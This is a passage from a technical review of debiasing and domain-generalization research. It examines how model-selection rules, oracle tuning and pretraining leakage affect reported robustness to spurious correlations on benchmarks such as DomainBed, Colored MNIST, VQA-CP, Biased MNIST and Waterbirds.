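Every method helped, but by at most 3.3 points. Even that is probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues used oracle selection, choosing the settings on validation data from the same 14 datasets. Always guessing the most common label would score 47.1%, and a random forest with 19 handmade features scored 53.2%, more than any debiased network. BERT scored 62.2% without debiasing.

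Averages over real datasets don't show whether a model has stopped using shortcuts or switched to others. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two biases in each of six artificial datasets and debiased BERT against only one, so that the other could represent an unknown bias. They then measured how often the model's predictions followed each bias, where 50% means the bias has no influence.

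Example reweighting and product of experts brought the targeted bias down to about 50% in all six datasets. They also made the models rely *more* on the hidden bias in all six. These are the figures for the hidden bias in the three datasets with ordinary sentences:

| Task | Ordinary BERT | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
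| Logic | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Commonsense pronouns | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

Confidence regularization increased reliance on the hidden bias in only three of the six datasets, but it also removed less of the targeted bias in some of them. The planted biases were strong and easy to learn, so the effect may be weaker in real data. Still, a challenge set for the targeted bias would have shown nearly complete success in cases where the model had only switched to another shortcut.

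In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this in question answering. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and measured its reliance on seven features, such as the length of the answer and its distance from words in the question. In one case, learned-mixin reduced reliance on the feature it targeted by 2.6 points but increased reliance on answer length by 3.0.

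They also found that a model can score better on other datasets without relying less on a shortcut. When they aimed confidence regularization at word distance, the average score on three other question answering datasets rose by 2.8 points, but the model's reliance on word distance also rose by 1.1. Models trained on other datasets often relied on the same features as models trained on SQuAD, so a shortcut can remain useful when the dataset changes. The cross-dataset gains in language inference could likewise have come without any drop in reliance on shortcuts.

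Their study also offers a rare chance to compare the bias used for tuning with others. Mikula and colleagues chose the settings for learned-mixin and confidence regularization on word distance, and then applied the methods to five other biases without retuning most of them. The table gives the average change in F1, which here measures how well the answers match, over the three other datasets:

| Method | Aimed at word distance | Aimed at the five other biases (average) | Difference |
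|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | +0.6 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Confidence regularization | +2.8 | +2.2 | 0.6 |
| Learned-mixin | −1.3 | −6.1 | 4.8 |

Both tuned methods did best on word distance, the bias used for tuning. Resampling, which repeats underrepresented examples and has no debiasing strength to tune, also did 1.3 points better on word distance than on the other biases, so word distance may be easier to correct. After allowing for that, learned-mixin still did about 3.5 points better on word distance, while confidence regularization did no better. Of the two, only learned-mixin has a penalty to set, and Mikula and colleagues chose 0.4 for their bias-only model instead of the 2.0 that Clark and colleagues had used on Adversarial SQuAD.

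## Domain generalization and the DomainBed experiments

The reruns of debiasing methods on HANS changed other parts of training along with the selection rule, so they can't isolate the effect of selection. An image classification study from 2020 comes closer to isolating it, because it applied three selection rules to the same methods, datasets and random settings.

### The task and three ways to choose a model

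In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain not used in training. The domains in PACS, a standard dataset, are photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A researcher might train on the first three and test on sketches, hoping that whatever predicts the label in every training domain will also predict it in a new one.

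If the test domain is really unseen, there can be no validation data from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that some earlier papers chose their settings with poorly understood heuristics and others didn't describe the choice at all, so readers couldn't rule out tuning on test data. They compared three rules:

- *Training-domain validation.* Hold out part of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that test examples resemble training examples.
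- *Leave-one-domain-out.* With three training domains, train each configuration three times, leaving out a different domain each time, and measure its accuracy on the missing one. Choose the configuration with the best average and retrain it on all three. This assumes that the training and test domains all come from one larger population of domains.
- *Oracle selection.* Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the test domain. This requires data that the task is supposed to rule out, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to 20 queries per method, one for each configuration. They looked only at the final checkpoint, which excludes early stopping.

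They built a software package called DomainBed and used it to compare nine methods, including ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM), on seven datasets. For each method and each choice of test domain, they tried 20 random settings. They then repeated the whole study twice with new settings, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

The DomainBed experiments also split every domain into a large part for training or final testing and a small part for selection. Even oracle selection therefore uses different images from those used to compute the reported score. Any advantage of oracle selection must come from choosing settings or training runs that suit the test domain, not from sampling error.

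### Why validation accuracy favors color in Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets built around a spurious feature. The model has to sort handwritten digits, each in one of two colors, into two classes. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third.

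Suppose a researcher trains on the first two domains and tests on the third. A classifier that uses only color scores 85% on the training domains and 10% on the test domain, while one that uses only shape scores 75% on both. A researcher who selects by training-domain accuracy will pick the color classifier, and trying more configurations or using a larger validation set would not help.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to avoid this by penalizing features whose relation to the label varies between domains. The practical version of its loss is

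loss = Σ R_e + λ · Σ (dR_e/dw)², with the derivative taken at w = 1

where both sums run over the training domains, R_e is the average ordinary loss in domain e, and w is a factor that multiplies the model's output. The derivative is zero if rescaling the output would not lower the loss in that domain.

If the output is the log-odds of the label, the best value for a classifier that uses only shape is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both domains, so its penalty is zero. For color, the best value is 2.20 in the first domain and 1.39 in the second. No single value is best in both, so a classifier that uses color always has a nonzero penalty.

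That penalty is small, however. A color classifier has an average loss of about 0.42 per domain, against 0.56 for shape, and its total penalty before multiplying by λ is about 0.014. Among classifiers that use only one of the two features, IRM therefore favors shape only if λ is above about 20. Someone who chooses λ by training-domain accuracy will prefer values small enough to let the model use color.

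The results from the 2020 preprint follow this arithmetic closely. The columns show accuracy with each domain in turn as the test domain:

| Selection rule and method | Color agrees 90% | Color agrees 80% | Color agrees 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain, ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain, IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out, ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
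| Leave-one-domain-out, IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle, ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle, IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

Under oracle selection, IRM beats ERM by 11.7 points on average, and nearly all of the gain comes from the domain where color is misleading. IRM has no advantage under training-domain validation. The 20 random settings evidently included some that made IRM rely mostly on shape, but training-domain accuracy gave no reason to choose them. Oracle selection also helped ERM, though its 30% accuracy in the misleading-color domain is still below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

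Training-domain validation worked well when either of the other domains was the test domain. When the 80% and 10% domains are used for training, color agrees with the label only 45% of the time overall, so shape is the better predictor on the validation data too. The rule fails when the spurious feature correlates with the label in the same direction in every training domain, as length would if all of a reward model's preference data favored longer responses.

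### Why leave-one-domain-out did worse

Leaving out a domain for model selection gave the worst results of the three rules on Colored MNIST, even though it seems like a good way to simulate testing on a new domain. The likely reason is that only one domain is left to train on.

When the 90% domain is the test domain, the training domains are the ones where color agrees with the label 80% and 10% of the time. A model trained only on the first learns to follow color, which is right 80% of the time there but only 10% of the time in the held-out second domain. A model trained only on the second learns the opposite color rule, which is right 20% of the time in the first. A configuration that learns well therefore averages about 15% in validation, while one that hardly learns anything averages about 50% and gets selected. It may still hardly learn anything when retrained on both domains.

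IRM can't help at this stage, because its penalty compares domains. With a single training domain, there is always an output value for color that makes the derivative zero.

The same reasoning predicts about 50% when the 80% domain is the test domain. When the 10% domain is the test domain, color predicts the label well in both rounds of cross-validation, so a color classifier is selected and then scores 10% on the test. The predicted average across the three test domains is (50 + 50 + 10)/3 = 36.7%. In the published version of the study, ERM scored 36.7% under this selection rule, and eight of the 14 methods scored between 36.5% and 36.9%.

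The other six datasets have four or six domains, so at least two remain for training after one is held out for testing and another for validation. On these datasets, ERM's accuracy was on average only 0.8 points lower with leave-one-domain-out validation than with training-domain validation, compared with 17.8 points lower on Colored MNIST. Leave-one-domain-out validation still bases each choice on only three to five validation domains, and it favors settings that suit a smaller training set than the final model will have.

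### The preprint and the published version

The figures so far come from the preprint unless noted otherwise. For the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) reran the study with 14 methods and 58,000 networks. The main results held up, although the details changed:

| Selection rule | Version | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All datasets, ERM | All datasets, best other method |
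|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 2020 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Training-domain | 2021 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 66.6 | 67.5 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 2020 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 2021 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 65.0 (CORAL) |
| Oracle | 2020 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 2021 | 57.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 (CORAL) |

CORAL and MMD both push a network to represent images from different domains in statistically similar ways.

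Both versions state that no method beats ERM's average by more than one point under any model selection rule. This is true of the preprint, but in the published table CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. With three repetitions, a test would detect only large differences, so the lack of significance is weaker evidence of equal performance than it sounds.

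The ranking of the other methods was much less stable. MMD had the best average under two rules in the preprint, but in the published version it came second to last under one and tied for last under the other. Most of that drop came from the DomainNet dataset, where MMD's accuracy under oracle selection fell from 39.8% to 23.5%, with a standard error of 9.4 points.

The versions also differ on how often color agrees with the label in the second domain of Colored MNIST. The published version's appendix implies 70%, while the preprint's tables imply 80%. The argument about training-domain validation holds either way, because even at 70%, color would average 80% agreement across the training domains, compared with 75% for shape.

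In the preprint, the ERM baseline with training-domain validation beat the best published score on all four datasets compared, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. By the time of the conference version, a newer method called RSC had overtaken ERM on PACS with 87.8%, but ERM still led on the other three datasets and on the average of all four, by 81.9% to 81.6%.

Much of ERM's strength came from a larger network. Replacing ResNet-18, which some earlier papers used, with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any method gained over ERM in the comparison. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC, it scored 85.2% on PACS with training-domain validation and 86.2% with oracle selection, slightly below ERM in both cases. Oracle selection therefore accounts for only one point of the 2.6-point gap between their result and the 87.8% originally reported for RSC.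 Early stopping on test data, which their oracle doesn't allow, might account for more.

Scoring the same as ERM doesn't prove that the new methods are useless. Many of them become ERM when their penalty is set to zero, so selection by training-domain accuracy can remove the difference by favoring a penalty close to zero.

### Oracle scores as a measure of headroom

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, but they still see a use for it. They regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete, since nobody could apply it to a new domain. An incomplete method may still be a useful step, and its oracle score shows whether any of its settings produce a good model. For IRM on Colored MNIST, some do, and a better selection rule could close some or all of the 18.4-point gap between its training-domain score and its oracle score.

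Using a test-domain oracle to select models only works if researchers declare the selection rule, limit access to the test domain and compare oracle scores only with other oracle scores. Comparing IRM's oracle score of 70.2 with ERM's training-domain score of 52.0 would give an apparent gain of 18.2 points, but the gain is 11.7 points when compared with ERM's oracle score of 58.5.

The estimate of headroom can be too high or too low. It can be too low because oracle selection allows only 20 queries and no early stopping. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, ERM scored 0.4 points lower with oracle selection than with training-domain validation.

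The accuracy obtained by selecting models on the test domain can also be too high, because there may be no legitimate way to reach it. On Colored MNIST, selecting for equal accuracy across the training domains would favor a model that uses shape, which scores 75% in both, over one that uses color, which scores 90% in one and 80% in the other. But it would also favor random guessing unless the researcher required some minimum accuracy, and the right minimum depends on how much of the validation accuracy is due to the bias. The researcher therefore has to make an assumption about the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider that assumption part of the method, so they want the method's inventors to specify it. In some image benchmarks, researchers can instead use labels that mark which examples contradict the bias.

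A later paper shows how easily a gain under oracle selection can be reported as a general improvement. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) modifies AND-mask, an earlier method that updates a parameter only when the training domains agree on the direction of the update. The abstract claims a significant improvement over the state of the art on Colored MNIST but doesn't mention the selection rule, which the tables label clearly. With oracle selection, SAND-mask scored 62.3% and ERM 57.8%, but with training-domain validation the scores were 51.8% and 51.5%. Even with oracle selection, four other methods scored higher than SAND-mask, including IRM at 67.7%.

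The same paper has a result where the selection rule changes the ranking. Spirals is a synthetic dataset with 16 domains, introduced with AND-mask:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8 | 94.2 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 89.0 |
| AND-mask | 88.0 | 97.3 |
| SAND-mask | 49.2 | 91.1 |

ERM comes last under one selection rule and second under the other. AND-mask is the only method that does well without the oracle, so the choice of method can make a large difference even then. But AND-mask was originally tested on Spirals, and on DomainBed's seven datasets it averaged 65.5%, below ERM's 66.6%.

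### Invariant risk minimization on language inference

Colored MNIST is artificial, and real biases are rarely so simple. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRM on a series of increasingly realistic language inference tasks.

The first experiment used a toy task with almost the same structure as Colored MNIST. Each sentence was a single letter, to which an extra letter was added that matched the label in 80% of the examples in one training domain and 90% in the other. The real relation, between the original letter and the label, held in 75% of the training examples. In the test data, the extra letter was always misleading and there was no label noise. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% in the test, while IRM scored 75.4% in training and 100% in the test.

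Next, they trained BERT on SNLI with a planted token in each hypothesis, which matched the label in 70% of the pairs in one domain and 90% in the other. They compared it with a reference model trained on the original SNLI, without planted tokens:

| Model | Token matches 80% of test labels | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

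When the tokens are always misleading, ERM scores 9.8 points below the reference model, and IRM recovers 4.3 of those points. The gap is smaller than in the toy task because an ordinary BERT model can extract enough information from the sentences that it doesn't depend entirely on the token.

Real biases aren't already sorted into domains, so Dranker and colleagues constructed the domains themselves. They used a bias-only model to separate the pairs that follow a bias from those that contradict it, then mixed them to create two training domains with different strengths of the bias. The bias is therefore known, even though the IRM loss doesn't describe it.

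When the bias came from clues in the hypothesis, accuracy on the pairs that contradict it rose from 62.6% with ERM to 65.1% with IRM. For word overlap, the F1 score on such pairs rose from 62.7 to 64.1, but the standard deviations across seeds were 2.0 and 3.9 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

On HANS, the IRM models trained against word overlap did worse than ERM. The results by label help explain why. IRM improved on entailments with little word overlap but got slightly worse on non-entailments with high overlap, which are the examples that reveal whether a model uses shortcuts. So a method aimed at word overlap can improve on one test of it and fail on another. Dranker and colleagues conclude that IRM may reduce the biases its training domains target without reducing other types.

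In all these experiments, selecting models on data like the training data would have favored ERM. It scored higher in training on the toy task and on test pairs with the usual share of matching tokens. With the real biases, it did better on pairs that follow the bias and on unbiased pairs, which together make up most of the training data.

In-distribution validation was still useful for catching broken runs. When Dranker and colleagues reduced the training data, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy on both the training and validation data. A researcher can discard such runs without looking at out-of-distribution data, even if in-distribution accuracy doesn't help rank the rest.

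### Leakage through pretraining

Even a careful selection rule can't keep the test domain unseen if the model was pretrained on similar data. DomainBed starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet for all datasets except the two based on MNIST, and several of its test domains are ordinary photos like those in ImageNet.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measures how much this matters by comparing two ways to use a pretrained network. Fine-tuning trains the whole network on the training domains, while linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. If test accuracy depended mainly on what the network learned from the training domains, fine-tuning should clearly beat linear probing.

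| Test domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photos | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57 |
| Office-Home, art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62 |
| Office-Home, product images | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92 |
| PACS, art | 71.8 | 86.1 | 128 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 | 149 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 | 210 |

The last column is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Linear probing scores higher in the domains closest to ImageNet, while fine-tuning scores 31 points higher on sketches, the most distant domain. This fits the idea that some of the accuracy on photo-like domains comes from ImageNet and not from generalizing across the training domains.

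Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning damages useful general features, which would favor linear probing even without any overlap between ImageNet and the test domain. The experiments with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels, don't fully settle which explanation is right. With one such method, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%, reversing the earlier result. That may mean there was less leakage, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* argues, but it may also mean the features were less useful until the network was fine-tuned. Fine-tuned accuracy was also 8.2 points lower than with labeled pretraining.

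Either way, an advantage on such a benchmark may only show that a method preserves pretrained features better. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* therefore recommends self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch, and its rankings of ten methods changed under these rules. This stricter test is less realistic, because developers use the best pretrained models they can get. Leakage from pretraining is a bigger problem for systems built on large language models because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out, using a pretrained model brings its entire pretraining dataset into development. If that dataset contains texts about a bias or examples from its test set, choosing the most robust model may mean choosing the one with the most exposure to the test.

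### Benchmarks that hardly test spurious correlations

The selection problem looks much smaller without Colored MNIST. Across the seven datasets in the preprint, oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 1.9 points on average. Nearly all of the gain came from Colored MNIST (6.5 points) and Terra Incognita (5.5 points), a dataset of camera-trap photos of wild animals from four locations. On the other five datasets, the effect ranged from −0.4 to 1.4 points.

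*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* found similarly small effects on two larger datasets, DomainNet and NICO++. It also tested a remedy, which is to require one setting to serve several test domains:

| Test domains | Oracle gain with a separate setting for each domain | Oracle gain with one setting for all three |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.04 |
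| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The remedy reduced the gain by 35% to 79%, but like the shared configuration that Ghaddar and colleagues used, it only helps when the test domains favor different settings. It also would not detect whether a team had tried many settings on the test domains, published a narrow search range around the best ones, and then followed the official procedure.

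Most of these datasets can't show how harmful tuning on the test distribution is for spurious correlations, so these small numbers don't establish that it is mostly harmless. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in the preprint, Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the domain changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it mainly changes what the images look like. A cartoon dog is harder to recognize than a photo of a dog, but no feature that indicated "dog" in the photos systematically indicates "horse" in the cartoons.

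When domains differ only in appearance, whatever improves accuracy on the training domains tends to improve it on the test domain too. That would explain why a larger network helped more than any specialized method, and why training-domain validation came close to the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on a new domain depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet.

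Terra Incognita may be a partial exception. Its camera locations have different backgrounds, and a background can become a spurious feature if some species appear mostly in front of it. This might be why the oracle helped so much there, though the DomainBed experiments don't test that explanation.

Claims of robustness to unknown biases concern cases like the third domain of Colored MNIST, where a feature that helped in training becomes misleading. On that domain, selecting models with the oracle instead of training-domain validation raised IRM's accuracy from 10.1% to 65.2%. Averaged over all seven datasets, six of which contain no such reversal, the gain was only 3.2 points.

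## Image benchmarks where tuning data revealed the bias

The success of invariant risk minimization depends on the tuning data, and so does the success of some methods whose main appeal is that they need no information about the bias during training.

### Answer frequencies in VQA-CP

Visual question answering models answer a question about an image, usually by picking from a list of over a thousand answers. Many answers are easy to guess without the image. In VQA v2, the most popular dataset, most questions asking whether something is in the image have the answer "yes". VQA-CP (for "changing priors") splits the same data differently so that such guesses are often wrong. Questions with the same first few words and the same answer form a group, and each group is randomly assigned to training or test. An answer that is common for one type of question in training therefore tends to be rare for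 that type in the test.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* lists three practices that undermine this benchmark:

- Most methods exploit knowledge of how the split was built. Some even take the question's opening words as an input, although those words define the split.
- VQA-CP has no official validation set, and almost all researchers select models on the test set.
- To check that a method still works on ordinary data, researchers retrain it on VQA v2. Opposite answers are about equally common there, so a method that just avoids the most frequent training answers does little visible damage.

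The study also tests several methods that are useless by design. One ignores the image and reads only the first few words of the question to identify its type. It then picks an answer at random, with a probability inversely proportional to how often that answer appears in the training data for that type of question. If 80% of the training answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", it answers "no" 80% of the time.

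| Method | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions | All test questions | All held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary model, top answer banned | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
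| Random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |
| Best published score in each column | 72.8 | 31.1 | 47.2 | 52.0 | – |

Inverted random answers beat every published method in the comparison by at least 10 points on yes/no questions and 18 on number questions.

The random-image penalty is closer to published methods. It pairs training questions with random images and penalizes the model, with strength λ, for still giving the correct answer a high score. The penalty doesn't use the test frequencies, but a strong one pushes the model away from common training answers, which on VQA-CP means toward common test answers. A researcher who tunes λ for the overall test score will choose 12 and report a gain of 16.6 points over the ordinary model. On "other" questions, where guessing rarely works, that setting gains only 0.3 points. The best λ for those questions is 5, which gains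 2.0 points.

Retraining a model hides how much accuracy it lost. With λ = 12, accuracy on questions held out from the training data fell by 10.5 points, but a copy retrained on VQA v2 lost only 2.7. The study therefore recommends testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on "other" questions.

Some published methods still improve test accuracy under this stricter comparison. For example, unshuffling, trained and tested only on "other" questions, raised test accuracy from 43.3% to 48.1% and lost 0.8 points on held-out training questions.

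Information about the test set can also enter through extra training data. Two methods used human annotations of the relevant image regions, which were available for only some of the training questions. Those questions happen to have an answer distribution closer to the test set's than the rest of the training data does. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helped the two methods.

### Several biases at once in Biased MNIST

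VQA-CP tests a single kind of bias. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST, a dataset with seven. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell, and the model has to name the digit. The seven spurious features are the digit's color and position, the background color, the type and color of a texture, and the shape and color of distracting objects in the other cells. In training, each feature takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time, so 70% of the 1s might be green. In the test, it takes that value 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten values.

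They compared seven methods with ordinary training. Five of the methods receive bias labels during training. The other two do not: Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples it finds hard, while spectral decoupling penalizes extreme outputs to keep one feature from dominating. The table also includes CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos in which the model has to recognize blond hair and blond men make up only 0.86% of the training images. The scores are averages over groups, with each group counting equally:

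| Method | Bias labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3 | 42.0 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 |
| Group DRO (focuses on the group with the highest loss) | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 |
| RUBi (uses a bias-only model) | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 |
| Learning Not to Learn (adversarial) | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 |
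| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 |

Group DRO came second on CelebA and last on Biased MNIST, while Learning from Failure came last on CelebA and first on Biased MNIST. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.48. With only eight entries, this could be due to chance, and the CelebA scores come from single runs. Still, someone who used CelebA to choose a method for Biased MNIST would have done badly.

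Even the two methods that trained without bias labels got help from them in tuning. Shrestha and colleagues chose every method's settings by validation accuracy with all groups weighted equally, which requires knowing which group each validation example belongs to.

They then studied what happens when the weighting changes. They trained nine models per method, with different learning rates and regularization strengths, and selected among them by

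Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

where p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g is the accuracy on it. With α = 1, this is ordinary average accuracy. With α = 0, all groups count equally, and with negative α, rare groups count most.

Suppose 90% of the examples follow the bias. Model A gets 95% of these right but only 40% of the rest, while model B gets 88% and 80%. (These numbers are invented.)

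| | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45.5 | 67.5 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| Model B | 80.8 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

Average accuracy selects model A, although B is twice as good on the examples that contradict the bias.

On CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues varied α from −1 to 2. Accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, group DRO and RUBi, the three label-using methods that beat ordinary training, so the size of their lead depends on the tuning data. Accuracy varied least for Learning Not to Learn and invariant risk minimization, but neither beat ordinary training.

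Shrestha and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the published CelebA results for Learning from Failure. Its default setting for amplifying the bias, 0.7, gave 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the others. A setting of 0.1 worked best overall. The original paper didn't explain how to choose this setting.

On Biased MNIST, the same combination of learning rate and regularization worked best for every method, and other combinations lowered accuracy on both common and rare groups. The best combination used weak regularization. Earlier work on datasets with one bias had found that group upweighting and group DRO need strong regularization, but this did not hold on Biased MNIST, which has seven biases.

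When Shrestha and colleagues labeled only one of several biased features, models trained with group upweighting, group DRO or RUBi relied less on it but still relied heavily on the others. With more features labeled, all five label-based methods still performed worse than ordinary training, and group DRO, RUBi and invariant risk minimization got worse as the number of labeled features grew. Seven features with ten values each define at least ten million groups, so most groups have no training images.

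One result suggests that a list of known biases can go out of date when the architecture changes. The networks made little use of the digit's position. Their accuracy was only 2.2 to 8.7 percentage points higher when the position matched the digit. After Shrestha and colleagues added layers that give the networks access to coordinates, the gap grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

### Group labels in Just Train Twice

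Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that needs no group labels for the training data. Honda and colleagues later reran it on language inference under the name JTT. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Repeat each of these examples λ times in the training data.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset.

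The first model must be trained only briefly, so that it still relies on the shortcut. If it trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions and there are few errors left to collect.

In Waterbirds, a standard test for such methods, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear against the matching background of water or land. About 12 of every 1,000 training images show a waterbird on land. The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that the first model gets about 55 of the 1,000 wrong, including 10 or 11 of those 12. With λ = 50, waterbirds on land would then make up about 14% of the enlarged dataset instead of 1.2%.

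Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. This requires a validation set with labels for both bird and background. They also tested what happens without those labels, by tuning the same methods for average accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
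|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO (focuses on the highest-loss examples) | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Just Train Twice lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when it was not tuned for that measure. Ordinary training that was tuned for it scored 72.6% and 47.2%, so the tuning target mattered more than which of the two methods was used.

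Average accuracy favors too little debiasing here, as MNLI accuracy did for the methods tested on HANS. On Waterbirds, the version tuned for the worst group had an average accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularization and longer training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range, so someone guessing T could easily choose a bad value.

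### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

Class labels are available in any classification dataset, so one way to avoid group labels is to select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested this rule as part of a comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they used several measures to decide when to stop training, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of an oracle that picks the best stopping point:

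| Validation measure | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters. Averaged over all methods, their results were less than two points lower than with group labels for validation.

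Without group labels, Just Train Twice and ordinary training were practically tied on average over all 12 datasets, at 60.1% and 59.9%, but they differed more on individual datasets. Just Train Twice scored 71.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training, and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 57.6%. Most of the advantage that Liu and colleagues had reported disappeared without the validation labels, although differences in the training setup may have contributed.

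Worst-class accuracy works best when the bias hurts one class more than the others. On CelebA, a model that predicts that men aren't blond makes its extra mistakes in the blond class, which is also the rarer one. If the bias affects every class equally, worst-class accuracy can't reveal it. Suppose the invented example has two classes with the same share of exceptions. Model A then scores 89.5% on both classes and model B scores 87.2%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy favors A, just as selecting by average accuracy does.

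The 1.8-point gap from the oracle also covers only one known attribute per dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest studying how selection rules perform when reducing reliance on one spurious attribute increases reliance on another.

Other researchers have adopted the rule. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tries average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy for model selection, and uses worst-class accuracy for comparisons without group labels.

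### Inferring the groups with cross-risk minimization

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, instead try to infer the groups from the data. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two copies of a network, each on a random half of the training data. When one copy confidently mislabels an example from the other's half, XRM may replace the example's label with the wrong prediction. The probability of this is

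(p − 1/n) · n/(n − 1)

where p is the confidence in the prediction and n is the number of classes. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label with a probability of 0.8, and one made with 55% confidence does so with a probability of 0.1. Each network thus learns from the other's mistakes, and both come to rely more and more on the shortcut.
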